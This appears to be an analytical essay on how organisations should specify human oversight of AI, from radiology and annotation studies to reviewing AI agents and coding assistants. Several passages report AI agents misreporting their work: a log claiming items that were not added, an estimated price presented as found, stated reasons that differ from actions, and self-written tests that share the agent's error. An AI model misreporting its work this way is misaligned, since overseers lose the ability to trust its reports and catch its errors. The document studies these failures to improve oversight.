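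In ScreenTrustCAD, another breast-screening study, radiologists could not see the AI's result, and any examination above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that one radiologist plus the AI detected cancer at least as well as two radiologists, within the study's margin. Although the AI and the radiologists did the same task, the arrangement could still work because the study had fixed in advance what would happen when they disagreed, so no radiologist had to decide alone how far to trust the AI. Having a human repeat the AI's task can therefore work if the organisation has a rule for combining the answers.

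### Lost skill and unready systems

One objection to role separation is that people lose skills they no longer practise. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics started using AI and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have come to depend on the software. But this was a single before-and-after comparison, and something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed at the same time.

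If the effect is real, it is a problem for all three models. A radiologist who always receives a prepared summary may get worse at searching a patient's file. One who sees only the cases that are difficult for the AI has fewer normal scans to compare them with, and she becomes a poorer backup when the software fails.

MASAI can't settle this because its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read examinations from the AI group or the control group. They therefore read without AI in about half their sessions, which may have kept their skills fresh. Radiologists at a clinic that moves all its screening to AI support would lose that practice unless the clinic set aside some sessions for unaided reading. According to the Lund press release, many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening, so researchers could measure how well radiologists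 there read without AI before and after the change.

The other objection is that many AI systems aren't good enough to have a role of their own. Rajpurkar partly agrees. He and Topol look forward to general systems that can handle routine tasks, prepare cases and draft reports about as well as a senior trainee, but Rajpurkar told RSNA, "We're not there yet." They want hospitals to run pilot programmes first and publish the results, and suggest that independent bodies certify systems for clinical use.

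Some systems have gone into use without that kind of scrutiny. Sánchez describes a deployed sepsis warning system that did badly when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a hospital had used such a system to decide which patients a doctor should see, a clear division of labour would have kept doctors away from many of the patients who needed them.

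The Swedish researchers had better grounds for relying on their software. In earlier studies of the same version, 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening had received a score of 10, so the researchers could consider having a single radiologist read examinations with lower scores. That evidence applies only to that version. A clinic that buys a competitor's software or installs an update would have to establish again how many cancers score below the threshold before letting one radiologist read low-scoring examinations alone.

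## Writing the specification of an oversight role

The Swedish breast-screening trial couldn't show how much its precise instructions contributed to its results. A few other experiments have changed only the instructions people received or what they were held accountable for. None of these involved doctors checking AI drafts, so they give only indirect evidence about how to word an oversight role.

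### How much the wording matters

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested three descriptions of the same job on 307 people from an online labour platform. Each person looked at 100 photographs of building entrances and marked each entrance as barrier-free for a wheelchair user or not. The researchers assigned everyone at random to one of three instructions, which stayed on the screen:

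- The vague standard was that wheelchair users must be able to get in without another person's help.
- The incomplete rules ruled out steps but allowed a small doorstep or kerb if it was technically necessary. Ramps had to be easy to use and safe.
- The full rules also ruled out steps, but limited a doorstep or kerb to 2 cm and required ramps to have a handrail as well as being easy to use and safe.

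People with the full rules were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the incomplete rules and 74.9% for the vague standard. The chance to earn a bonus made much less difference. Half the participants could earn £3 on top of their £4.50 pay if they did well on ten randomly chosen photographs, and they were right 80.1% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the rest. Instructions mattered most for entrances that had a barrier. People with the vague standard identified 60% of these, while people with the full rules identified 76%.

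The researchers had labelled the photographs using the full rules, so the group given those rules knew the marking criteria. Someone given the vague standard who accepted a sound ramp without a handrail was marked wrong, although a wheelchair user might have agreed with her. Most of the improvement, 8.8 of the 10.7 percentage points, is the difference between the full rules and the incomplete ones, which lacked the handrail requirement and the 2 cm limit. The experiment therefore shows that people do badly against a criterion nobody has told them about, not that rules make them better judges of accessibility. A hospital creates the same problem if it expects doctors to open the patient's file but tells them only to "review" the draft.

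Participants with the full rules took slightly longer, 2.95 seconds per photograph compared with 2.56 for those with the vague standard. In that group, but not in the other two, those who spent longer were also more accurate. Participants chose their own pace, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that giving an overseer more time may achieve little unless she knows what to look for.

The evidence on accountability is thinner. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied what people were accountable for when they worked with an automated aid. Wilkins, in a university thesis, cites it as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that most accountability research has looked at how people deal with each other. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had real pilots fly scenarios where relying on the automation could lead to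 errors, and found that making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance. The researchers then looked separately at pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance. Such a feeling may matter, but these pilots could have been more careful to begin with, and an employer can't create the feeling just by writing "you are accountable" in a job description.

Telling people about a system's limits may not be enough either. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a simulated flying task in which 80 students steered and watched gauges. Half had an automated aid that told them when to act, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid gave six wrong instructions, and on average these students followed 3.92 of them. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students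 without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They also didn't trust it blindly, since they estimated its accuracy at about 82% when it was actually 94%. They could have made a reliable comparison on the same screen but often didn't, perhaps because steering took most of their attention. A specification should therefore make the comparison a step in the work and set aside time for it, rather than just warn the overseer that the system can fail.

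When instructions are loose, overseers interpret the task differently. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. They had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many rechecked every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for points the AI had awarded unjustly, concentrated on borderline cases, or chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The researchers had encouraged them to think about different approaches, which explains some of the variety. Even so, participants named a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks as one of their main needs.

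### A framework for describing the role

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework for human oversight at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre. They call oversight deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them. It isn't enough for a doctor to happen to notice mistakes while using a tool. They also judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

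Oversight can reduce harm in more or less demanding ways. An overseer may only have to take over when the system fails, or she may have to find and override wrong outputs. In the most demanding version, she corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, ideally so well that she and the system do better together than either does alone. The organisation should specify in the job description which of these it expects. Someone who only takes over in a breakdown needs to know when the system is down and how to work without it, but doesn't have to reread every draft.

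The framework's task layer contains the job, the AI system, the people who use the system and the organisation's rules for doing the job. The oversight layer contains the job of watching all of this and has its own goals, tools, staff and rules. One person can work in both layers.

Oversight also happens at different speeds. Gaube and colleagues work this out in detail for their head CT example.

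| | Real-time oversight | Systemic oversight | Compliance oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The radiologist reading the scan | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies |
| What they watch | The AI's output, the image, earlier scans and the patient's information | Alert rates, overrides, incident reports and processing times | Audit findings, reports of harm and departures from the approved use |
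| How often | Continuously, during clinical work | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | At scheduled audits, and after serious incidents |
| What they can do | Override the output, look again, ask a colleague or alert the clinical team | Retrain the system, change the working rules or suspend its use | Require changes, or restrict or withdraw approval |

In every layer, the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then monitors the effect of her intervention. A doctor who finds the smoking history, judges the risk, decides to overrule "no follow-up" and changes the report has completed the first four steps for one patient. If she also tells the senior radiologist, he can start the same steps for the tool as a whole.

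### What the template revealed

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template with fields for each layer and each step. The fields for the overseers include competence, authority, duties, the threshold for a decision and the procedure for escalating a problem to someone with more authority or expertise. The fields for the process include which signals the overseer watches and how often, how she decides and what she records. The researchers filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head CT scans.

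In the insulin example, a person with type 1 diabetes wears a glucose sensor and a pump that adjusts her insulin, and she oversees the system in real time. If the system's recommendation doesn't fit how she feels, she can override the dose, change the target, switch off the automation or do a finger-prick test. The test gives her a measurement independent of the sensor she doubts.

In the hiring example, an AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager checks whether the score is usable for each applicant. A technician watches the system's results across groups of applicants, and a compliance officer judges whether reported problems are unfair.

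Gaube and colleagues say that documenting these roles and their decision thresholds revealed a risk that responsibility could become diffuse across "two formally designated overseers". They don't say which two, and the completed template has three. The clearest overlap is between the technician and the compliance officer. Either can send a warning or stop the system, and both are supposed to act at their own discretion. If scores for non-native speakers fell, the technician could report the drop and wait for a ruling on whether it was unfair, while the compliance officer assumed that the technician would already have stopped the system if the problem were serious.

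Letting either person stop the system is sensible, since one may be away, but neither has a duty to stop it at a particular point. An organisation can give several people the power to act, but it should name one person who must act and a deputy for when that person is absent.

The hiring manager similarly has a tool that shows the transcription error rate, but no figure above which she must ignore the score. In the head CT example, the researchers list "ambiguity about when intervention is required" as a risk, then leave the radiologist free to accept, reject or ignore the AI's output. That freedom may be right for an expert, but the example also shows that someone can fill in the whole template without settling when the overseer must intervene.

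The template covers verification much better than explanation or communication. It has a field for the rationale behind a decision, but it doesn't prompt whoever fills it in to consider what the affected person should be told. The evidence that it is useful is also limited, because the people who filled in the four examples had helped to write the framework. They say it exposed risks they might have overlooked, which is plausible, but nobody has compared organisations that use it with organisations that don't.

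### Whether anyone could do the job

A complete job description can still be impossible to carry out. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective. It is useful to check whether a draft specification allows the overseer to meet them before anybody starts work.

The overseer needs causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects in a way that matters. For a factory robot, this might require a stop button. For a tool that recommends university applicants, being able to disregard the recommendation and report the problem might be enough. Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an intervention that the workplace routinely ignores. The lung patient's doctor would have a pseudo-option if she could correct the report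 but the software still built the patient's letter from the original draft.

She also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. A radiologist can oversee the drafts without understanding how the model works, but she needs access to the patient's smoking history.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through. Fatigue or boredom can take this away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles in which so little happens that a normal person's mind would wander. A hospital that schedules a doctor to review forty drafts in an evening should ask whether she could still concentrate on the last ten.

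The remaining condition is fitting intentions: the overseer must want to reduce the risk. Pay and targets can work against this, for example if a doctor earns more by approving more reports. Faas and colleagues connect this condition with motivation, and argue that people who oversee AI for long periods need work that engages them and lets them contribute. This is another reason not to design the job as rechecking everything at high speed.

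According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility. If they are right, a hospital can use the same three conditions to help decide whom it can fairly blame.

The four questions are useful for rejecting hopeless arrangements early, but the conditions can't show that a role will work. Sterz and colleagues count an overseer's knowledge as sufficient if it lets her achieve her objectives, and an organisation can't find that out from a document. It has to measure how well she does, for instance by putting known errors in the drafts she checks.

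### What translators already have

Translators have edited machine drafts for years, and their industry has a standard for it. ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017), written for translation companies, their clients and editors, sets requirements for "full, human post-editing" of machine translation and for the people who do it. It covers the work before, during and after editing, with separate sections on the editor's tasks, final verification before delivery, feedback, and the competences and qualifications an editor needs. An annex covers agreements between clients and translation companies.

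The standard distinguishes full post-editing from light post-editing, which is less thorough. A trade article, *ISO 18587*, describes the result of full post-editing as comparable to a human translation. The standard's requirements apply to full post-editing, and light post-editing appears in an annex marked "informative", which gives only guidance.

The word "edit" is as vague as "review". A company that wants the gist of a foreign email needs less editing than one that is about to publish a contract. If the client and the translator specify the level of editing before the work starts, the client knows what it is paying for and the translator knows when she has finished.

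A hospital could apply the idea by defining two levels of checking. In a full check, the doctor compares every finding and recommendation with the scan, the patient's file and the guideline. In a light check, she reads the text for obvious mistakes. A light check may be enough for the layout of a letter, but the hospital shouldn't record it as verification of the medical content.

The comparison has limits. "Comparable to a human translation" is closer to a vague standard than to a rule. A translator can also check almost everything, including omissions, against the source text, whereas the doctor needs several sources that may be in different computer systems. And the existence of the ISO standard doesn't show that it helps editors find more errors. ISO has since marked the document for revision.

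### A specification for the scan

The hospital in the lung-nodule case could specify the doctor's work on chest CT drafts as follows. The figures are invented, and a real department would have to set its own.

| Part of the role | What the specification says |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep wrong findings and wrong follow-up advice from reaching patients and their doctors. |
| Person | The radiologist named on the rota, who has no other duties during the session. |
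| Verifying | Read the scan and note all findings, including each nodule and its size, before opening the draft. Look up smoking and family history, and compare any earlier scans. Work out the follow-up from the guideline, then compare findings and follow-up with the draft. |
| Explaining | Write one sentence giving the follow-up decision and the facts behind it. Note whether the draft changed the decision. |
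| Communicating | Note what the patient needs to know, what happens next and whom she can call. Check the finished letter against these notes before it goes out. |
| Standard | A draft is wrong if it omits a finding that needs action, gives a size that changes the guideline's advice, or recommends follow-up that doesn't fit the patient. Passing a wrong draft counts as ten times as bad as spoiling a right one. |
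| Evidence | The full scan, earlier scans, the patient's file and the current guideline, all available from the reporting screen. |
| Time | An average of 12 minutes per scan, and at most 18 scans in a four-hour session. |
| Permitted actions | Correct, reject or hold a report, ask for a second reading, or stop using drafts for the session. No report goes out without the radiologist's approval. |
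| Escalation | If evidence is missing or the answer is unclear, hold the report and call the duty consultant, who must respond the same day. Report any repeated type of error to the clinical safety officer. |
| Record | The radiologist's own findings, the sources she compared, the original draft, and every change with its reason. |

The usual alternative is one sentence: "A doctor reviews the report." One doctor could follow it by measuring the nodule and approving the draft, and another by tidying the grammar. If the former smoker's cancer then went unnoticed, the hospital could say the doctor should have looked at the file, but couldn't point to any instruction she had broken.

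Under the longer specification, the doctor finds the 5 mm nodule herself and has to look up the patient's smoking history. The guideline recommends a scan in 12 months, which doesn't match the draft. She corrects the report and writes, "Scan in 12 months because the patient smoked for thirty years." The notes for the letter give the patient the same plan. If the file won't open, the doctor holds the report and calls the consultant. A few such calls will show the hospital that its radiologists can't do the job it gave them, which a list of approvals might never show.

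The time limit is there so that the doctor can do what the other lines require. Eighteen scans at 12 minutes each take 216 minutes, which leaves 24 for breaks and phone calls. If the department sends her thirty scans, she has eight minutes for each and has to leave something out. The specification doesn't allow her to shorten the check without telling anyone, so this becomes a staffing problem that managers have to solve.

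The ten-to-one ratio also creates work. Based on the worked case of 1,000 outputs, the doctor should flag about a quarter of the drafts, or four or five per session. The consultant needs time for the ones the doctor can't settle herself, or the doctor will soon learn to stop calling.

This arrangement gives up much of the time the drafts might have saved, because the doctor reads every scan before she sees the AI's draft. A hospital could let her open the draft first for some types of scan. It should then write down which errors it expects her to miss more often, and have someone watch for them.

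The doctor's specification covers only real-time oversight. The hospital still needs a named senior radiologist to look for patterns each month and a compliance officer to check that it uses the tool as approved. Several people may suspend the tool for the whole department, but the clinical safety officer must do so when errors pass an agreed limit. A named deputy takes over when she is away.

### When rules crowd out judgment

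Detailed instructions could make an experienced doctor do worse than she would using her own judgment. She might fill in every line about nodules and overlook a swollen blood vessel because no line mentions it. She might also follow a guideline and recommend another scan for a patient too frail to be treated whatever it showed.

Legal scholars have long had a version of this argument, about rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard. The rule is easier to follow and enforce, but it treats an empty road and a crowded one alike. As Laux and colleagues explain, the usual view is that rules suit frequent and similar cases, while standards suit rare and varied ones whose details nobody can foresee. On this view, building entrances are better suited to rules than patients are, because they vary less.

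Laux and colleagues accept that rules aren't right for every task. Rules can suppress useful disagreement, and a standard lets experts use what they know. Only about a quarter of their participants had any experience of labelling data. A radiologist who already knows what a complete report contains might gain much less from written rules than these participants did, or might do worse with them.

The strongest reply is that a specification can fix what the doctor must look at and still let her decide what it means. Opening the patient's file suits a rule because it is almost always useful and takes little judgment. Whether a finding "needs action" is better left as a standard, and that wording covers the swollen blood vessel. For the frail patient, the doctor can depart from the guideline and record why, which also gives the hospital a true explanation if the family asks.

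A vague instruction also doesn't guarantee careful judgment. People who repeat a task many times may turn a standard into a private rule. Laux and colleagues give the example of someone labelling violent images who comes to treat every picture of a bleeding person as violence. They suggest that something similar may partly explain why their participants got faster, but they didn't test this. If it happens to doctors, "review the report" could become "check that the nodule is there" in one office and "read the last paragraph" in another, without anyone having chosen these rules or being able to correct them.

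Facebook has used both forms. Its public Community Standards are broad enough to need interpretation, and its internal Implementation Standards have specified how moderators should handle particular kinds of graphic image. Laux and colleagues call the evidence for this anecdotal, and it doesn't show that the moderators made better decisions.

The reply doesn't remove the risk that a radiologist will concentrate on whatever the form makes her record. A hospital could check by comparing how often radiologists report findings other than nodules before and after it introduces the specification. If they reported such findings less often while the patients stayed much the same, the form would need fewer lines about nodules, or a blank space that radiologists have to fill in first, describing the rest of the scan.

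## Defining the reviewer's task when the AI is an agent

The radiologist in the CT specification checks one draft before the report goes out. An AI agent's actions can take effect before anyone sees a finished product, so an organisation that uses agents has to decide when a person reviews the work as well as how.

### Four points at which a person can review

Magentic-UI, the experimental system that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied at Microsoft Research, uses a web browser on a person's behalf and gives that person several different oversight tasks. Users can edit the agent's plan before it starts, and they must approve irreversible actions. They can also watch the browser and take over. At the end, they get an answer to review, with a summary of how the agent reached it.

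| Review point | What the reviewer decides | What she needs to see | What she can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan, before the run | Whether these steps would achieve the goal | The goal, its limits and the alternatives | A sensible step that the agent later carries out badly |
| A single action, just before it takes effect | Whether this payment, message or deletion should go ahead | The exact action and the facts behind it | A mistake earlier in the run |
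| The run, while it continues | Whether to let it continue, correct it or stop it | What the agent is doing, as it does it | An error in a step that passes quickly or looks normal |
| The final product | Whether the result is right and complete | The result, and sources other than the agent's own account | Harm that the run has already done |

A reviewer may be asked to approve an agent's plan or action before it goes ahead, or to watch a run and stop it if necessary. Approval at one point is little evidence that the agent got the others right. For example, someone approving a payment for museum tickets may see that the museum and price are correct but still buy tickets for the wrong day, because the payment request doesn't show the date.

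### What people missed in the Microsoft studies

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. Among runs that finished in time and without technical problems, the person and the agent together produced wrong results in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer.

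The log of the agent's steps was available throughout, but participants found it long and repetitive. It could also be wrong. One participant believed the log when it recorded that the agent had put three items in the basket, although the browser showed two.

The researchers then tried three shorter displays. Participants, most of them from the first study, judged answers the agent had already produced. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A "citation" display explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A "specification" display listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests.

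| Display | Wrong answers that participants caught | Right answers that they accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with its own questions, so harder questions may explain some of the difference. Participants' written explanations of their decisions are more informative. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and one explained, "I could follow a similar process as it did." These participants were checking whether the agent's plan was plausible. An agent can visit the right website, open the right page and still read the wrong price, and a flowchart of its steps will not show the error.

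Participants also used the steps to find errors, so leaving them out didn't solve the problem. One participant saw from the sequence that the agent had never opened a review to check whether whoever wrote it had a child, which the question required. With the specification display, some felt lost without the order of events and went back to the full log more often than with the other two displays. A reviewer needs the steps to see where a fact came from and whether the agent skipped something, but to check the fact itself she has to compare it with its source.

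In the third study, the researchers tested a new display that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full log and links to websites. They compared it with the original display on 12 new people, and accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one. The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The gain came entirely from right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the old display. When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old.

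One likely reason is that the researchers, who prepared the ticks beside the requirements by hand, based them on the agent's own account. A requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete therefore got a green tick, and a reviewer who relied on that tick was checking the agent's answer against the agent's own assessment of it. The study was small, and participants could redo the task in a browser, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

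### When the reviewer's standard moves

Participants in the first study also changed their minds about what they wanted. Some added dishes after seeing the menu. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably enough. Aquarium prices varied by day, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices.

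This is reasonable when someone is running her own errand, and it means no list of requirements written in advance will be complete. It is riskier when she reviews work that affects other people, because if she sets the standard only after seeing the result, she may lower it to fit what the agent produced. She can reduce this risk by writing down the essential requirements before the run and recording any later change and the reason for it.

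### How developers oversee coding agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews from mid-2025 with 17 developers who used coding agents at work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers began their oversight before the agent did anything. They limited what it could do, for example with a list of things it must never delete, and wrote standing instructions about the project. They then planned with the agent, often breaking a task into pieces small enough to test separately.

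The developers rarely watched the agent work. The researchers suggest this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Watching also had limited value, since an agent's stated reasons didn't always match what it did, and correcting it halfway often failed. One developer found it easier to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

Most of the discussion was about reviewing finished code, where developers used four shortcuts:

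- They treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

They had practical reasons. Agents produced a lot of code, and developers found it slower to read than their own. If they asked for a correction, they might have to reread everything, because the agent could have changed something else. Developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that other teams would depend on, while another let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

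The researchers describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That is fair, but we can't tell from interviews how many errors got through. Tests are a good check if someone has worked out independently what the code should do. If the agent misunderstands the request and then writes the tests, the code and the tests can contain the same mistake. Reading every line can also fail. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Someone who doesn't know the language well can judge little more than whether the code looks right.

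### When output outgrows review

Shortcuts become harder to avoid as agents produce more. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

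The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a human review that included a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

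Reviewers commented on more pull requests over the period, but the total grew faster. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a human reviewer's comment rose from roughly 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. He and colleagues also found that changes the company labelled as AI-written drew slightly more human comments than similar changes by the same developer, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. The study doesn't describe an agreed way for reviewers to tell which changes deserved that time.

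The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that such measures miss many defects and provide little information about whether the code will be hard to maintain.

*When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026), based on interviews with five software practitioners, reports a failure of that slower kind. An engineering manager described a project where AI-written changes built up for months without enough review. When the design problems became visible, the team had to discard and rewrite a substantial feature. He thought that without AI they would have produced less code and perhaps noticed earlier. This is one person's account, but a count of changes undone within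 days or weeks would not have revealed the problem.

Reviewers also comment less in public projects. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. In early 2024, changes did not yet show traces of AI use. By mid-2026, reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 level on changes with such traces and to 46% on changes without them. Reviewers may have paid less attention, or the longer changes may have contained more routine code that needed no comment.

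### From reading every line to diagnosing on demand

The practitioners whom Stolze and Strässle interviewed responded by dividing the work into three layers. They wrote design rules for the AI to read before it generated code. They used software to check the result and block anything that broke a rule. People then concentrated on what the software couldn't judge, such as whether the design made sense and the team could maintain it. This moved much of the effort to the beginning. One architect estimated that two-thirds of the time went into refining the specification, and that reviewing a large AI-generated change by hand took three to four times as long as generating it.

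Another participant, a senior engineer, proposed a different standard for human understanding. Developers should be able to find out what the system had done, and why, whenever a question arose, using logs, diagrams and other tools. They would not need to understand every line when they approved it. Stolze and Strässle call this standard "operational explainability". The engineer later became a co-author of the paper, and the five interviews provide no test of whether teams can diagnose faults this way.

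One defence of this idea is that nobody knows every line of a large human-written program either. A team that can trace a fault quickly may be safer than one that read all the code last year and has forgotten it.

But diagnosis on demand begins only when somebody has noticed a problem. By then an error may have harmed people, and nobody may ever question an error that looks normal. Logs can also show what the code did but not why anyone chose that design. The manager who lost the feature said he could no longer change parts of a system because he couldn't trace why they were built that way.

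The standard also depends on reviewers who can still diagnose faults. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at finding faults. Developers also increasingly ask an AI system what a change does. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of respondents used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review.

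Bodkin and colleagues want people to understand the work when they approve it, at least in companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI. They propose a kind of audit, which no company has yet tried, where the responsible team explains a piece of work without AI help. No single person would have to know everything, but someone on the team would have to explain each important part of the design, how the software behaves and why the team built it that way. If nobody could, releases that depended on the work would stop until someone could.

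The choice between the two standards can depend on the change. The architect who estimated the review times said that a short-lived prototype might not need to be understood line by line, whereas changing the structure of a database required people to understand every statement. Diagnosis on demand is reasonable where faults are easy to notice and reverse, but where they are hidden or permanent, somebody has to understand the relevant code before it runs.

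### An agent's change to a payment system

Suppose an online coffee shop sometimes charges customers twice. When the connection drops, the app sends the payment again, and the shop's system treats it as a new purchase. The shop asks a coding agent to fix this and makes one engineer the approver. Her duties could be as follows.

| Stage | What the approver does | When she refuses or stops the work |
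|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Gives the agent a copy of the code and invented payments, with no access to real accounts | The agent can reach the live system |
| Plan | Writes down the cases the change must handle, then compares the plan with them | The plan leaves out a case |
| Single action: altering the payments database | Reads every statement, and tests both the change and its reversal on a copy | She can't explain a statement, or the reversal fails |
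| Run | Answers automatic alerts that the agent has changed a file outside the plan or has run for more than an hour | The agent has left the plan |
| Final product | Reads every line that affects whether a customer pays, and runs her own cases | A case fails, or she can't explain a line |
| Release | Sends 1% of payments through the new code and compares charges with orders the next day | An order has no charge, or more than one |

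Her cases include a payment that the app sends twice, which must produce one charge, and two separate purchases of the same coffee, which must produce two. The agent proposes giving each purchase an identifier and refusing a second charge with the same identifier. The plan is sensible, and she approves it. She also approves a new database column for the identifier, after testing it on a copy of the database.

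The agent then builds the identifier from the customer's name, the price and the minute of purchase. Its tests cover only repeated payments, and they all pass. But a customer who buys a coffee and then buys another in the same minute will pay for only one. Neither the plan nor the database change contains this error. The approver finds it when her second case fails, and she can see the cause in the line that creates the identifier.

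If she had relied on the agent's tests and the shop's ability to diagnose faults later, staff might have found the cause of the missing charge in the logs within minutes. But few customers would complain about a free coffee, so staff might never have looked. The comparison of charges with orders is there because the shop can't count on complaints to reveal this kind of mistake.

Once the agent has corrected the code, she records why she approved it and tells the support staff what customers will see when the system blocks a repeated payment. The rest of her role needs the same details as the radiologist's, including how much time she has and whom she can call. Her work may take half a day, even if the agent needed only ten minutes. He and colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity and to decide in advance which changes may go out without human review. The shop could let automatic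 checks alone approve a new colour for the payment button. Another change to the charging code has to wait if it arrives while she is still checking this one.

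## Testing whether the specified task is being done

The coffee shop's records show that the engineer approved the new charging code, but not whether she ran her own cases first. Similarly, a radiologist's signature shows only that she approved the report. A hospital that wants to know whether she read the scan, looked up the smoking history and worked out the follow-up has to test that separately.

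### Why overrides and activity prove little

An organisation might use the override rate, the share of AI outputs that an overseer changes or rejects. Suppose two overseers each check 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 50, so both have an override rate of 5%.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 45 | 5 |
| Right outputs overridden | 5 | 45 |
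| Wrong outputs passed | 5 | 45 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.5% | 4.7% |

Both overseers have an override rate of 5%, which matches the system's error rate, so a manager might think both are doing well. But Overseer B would have caught two or three errors by picking 50 outputs at random. If she introduces errors in half of the correct outputs she overrides, the final outputs contain about 67 errors, more than if nobody had checked.

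A fall in the rate is also hard to interpret, as it was when the US radiologists came to reject fewer of the AI's blood-clot alerts. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, treats the rate as a starting point for investigation. This is reasonable, since a hospital has reason to look at the cases of a doctor who never overrides anything.

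Recording what overseers do on screen doesn't solve the problem either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze, heart activity, mouse movements and keystrokes of 36 people working with a coding agent. Participants often missed defects in the agent's code that produced no visible failure, while feeling highly confident. They had run generic checks that couldn't expose the defect, or had seen evidence of it and misread it.

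### How to plant errors safely

To measure a hit rate, an organisation needs outputs that it already knows to be wrong. Airports have long produced them with software that adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of real bags, and records whether the screener checking the images notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests from 728 screeners at a European airport.

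A hospital could test the radiologists who check AI-drafted CT reports by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real drafts. It would first need to choose realistic errors. Drafts that radiologists have corrected are an easy source, but they supply only errors that somebody caught at the time. The hospital should add errors found later, for example at a patient's next scan. Errors that colleagues invent may be too familiar. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems make mistakes that differ from human ones and that reviewers may struggle to recognise.

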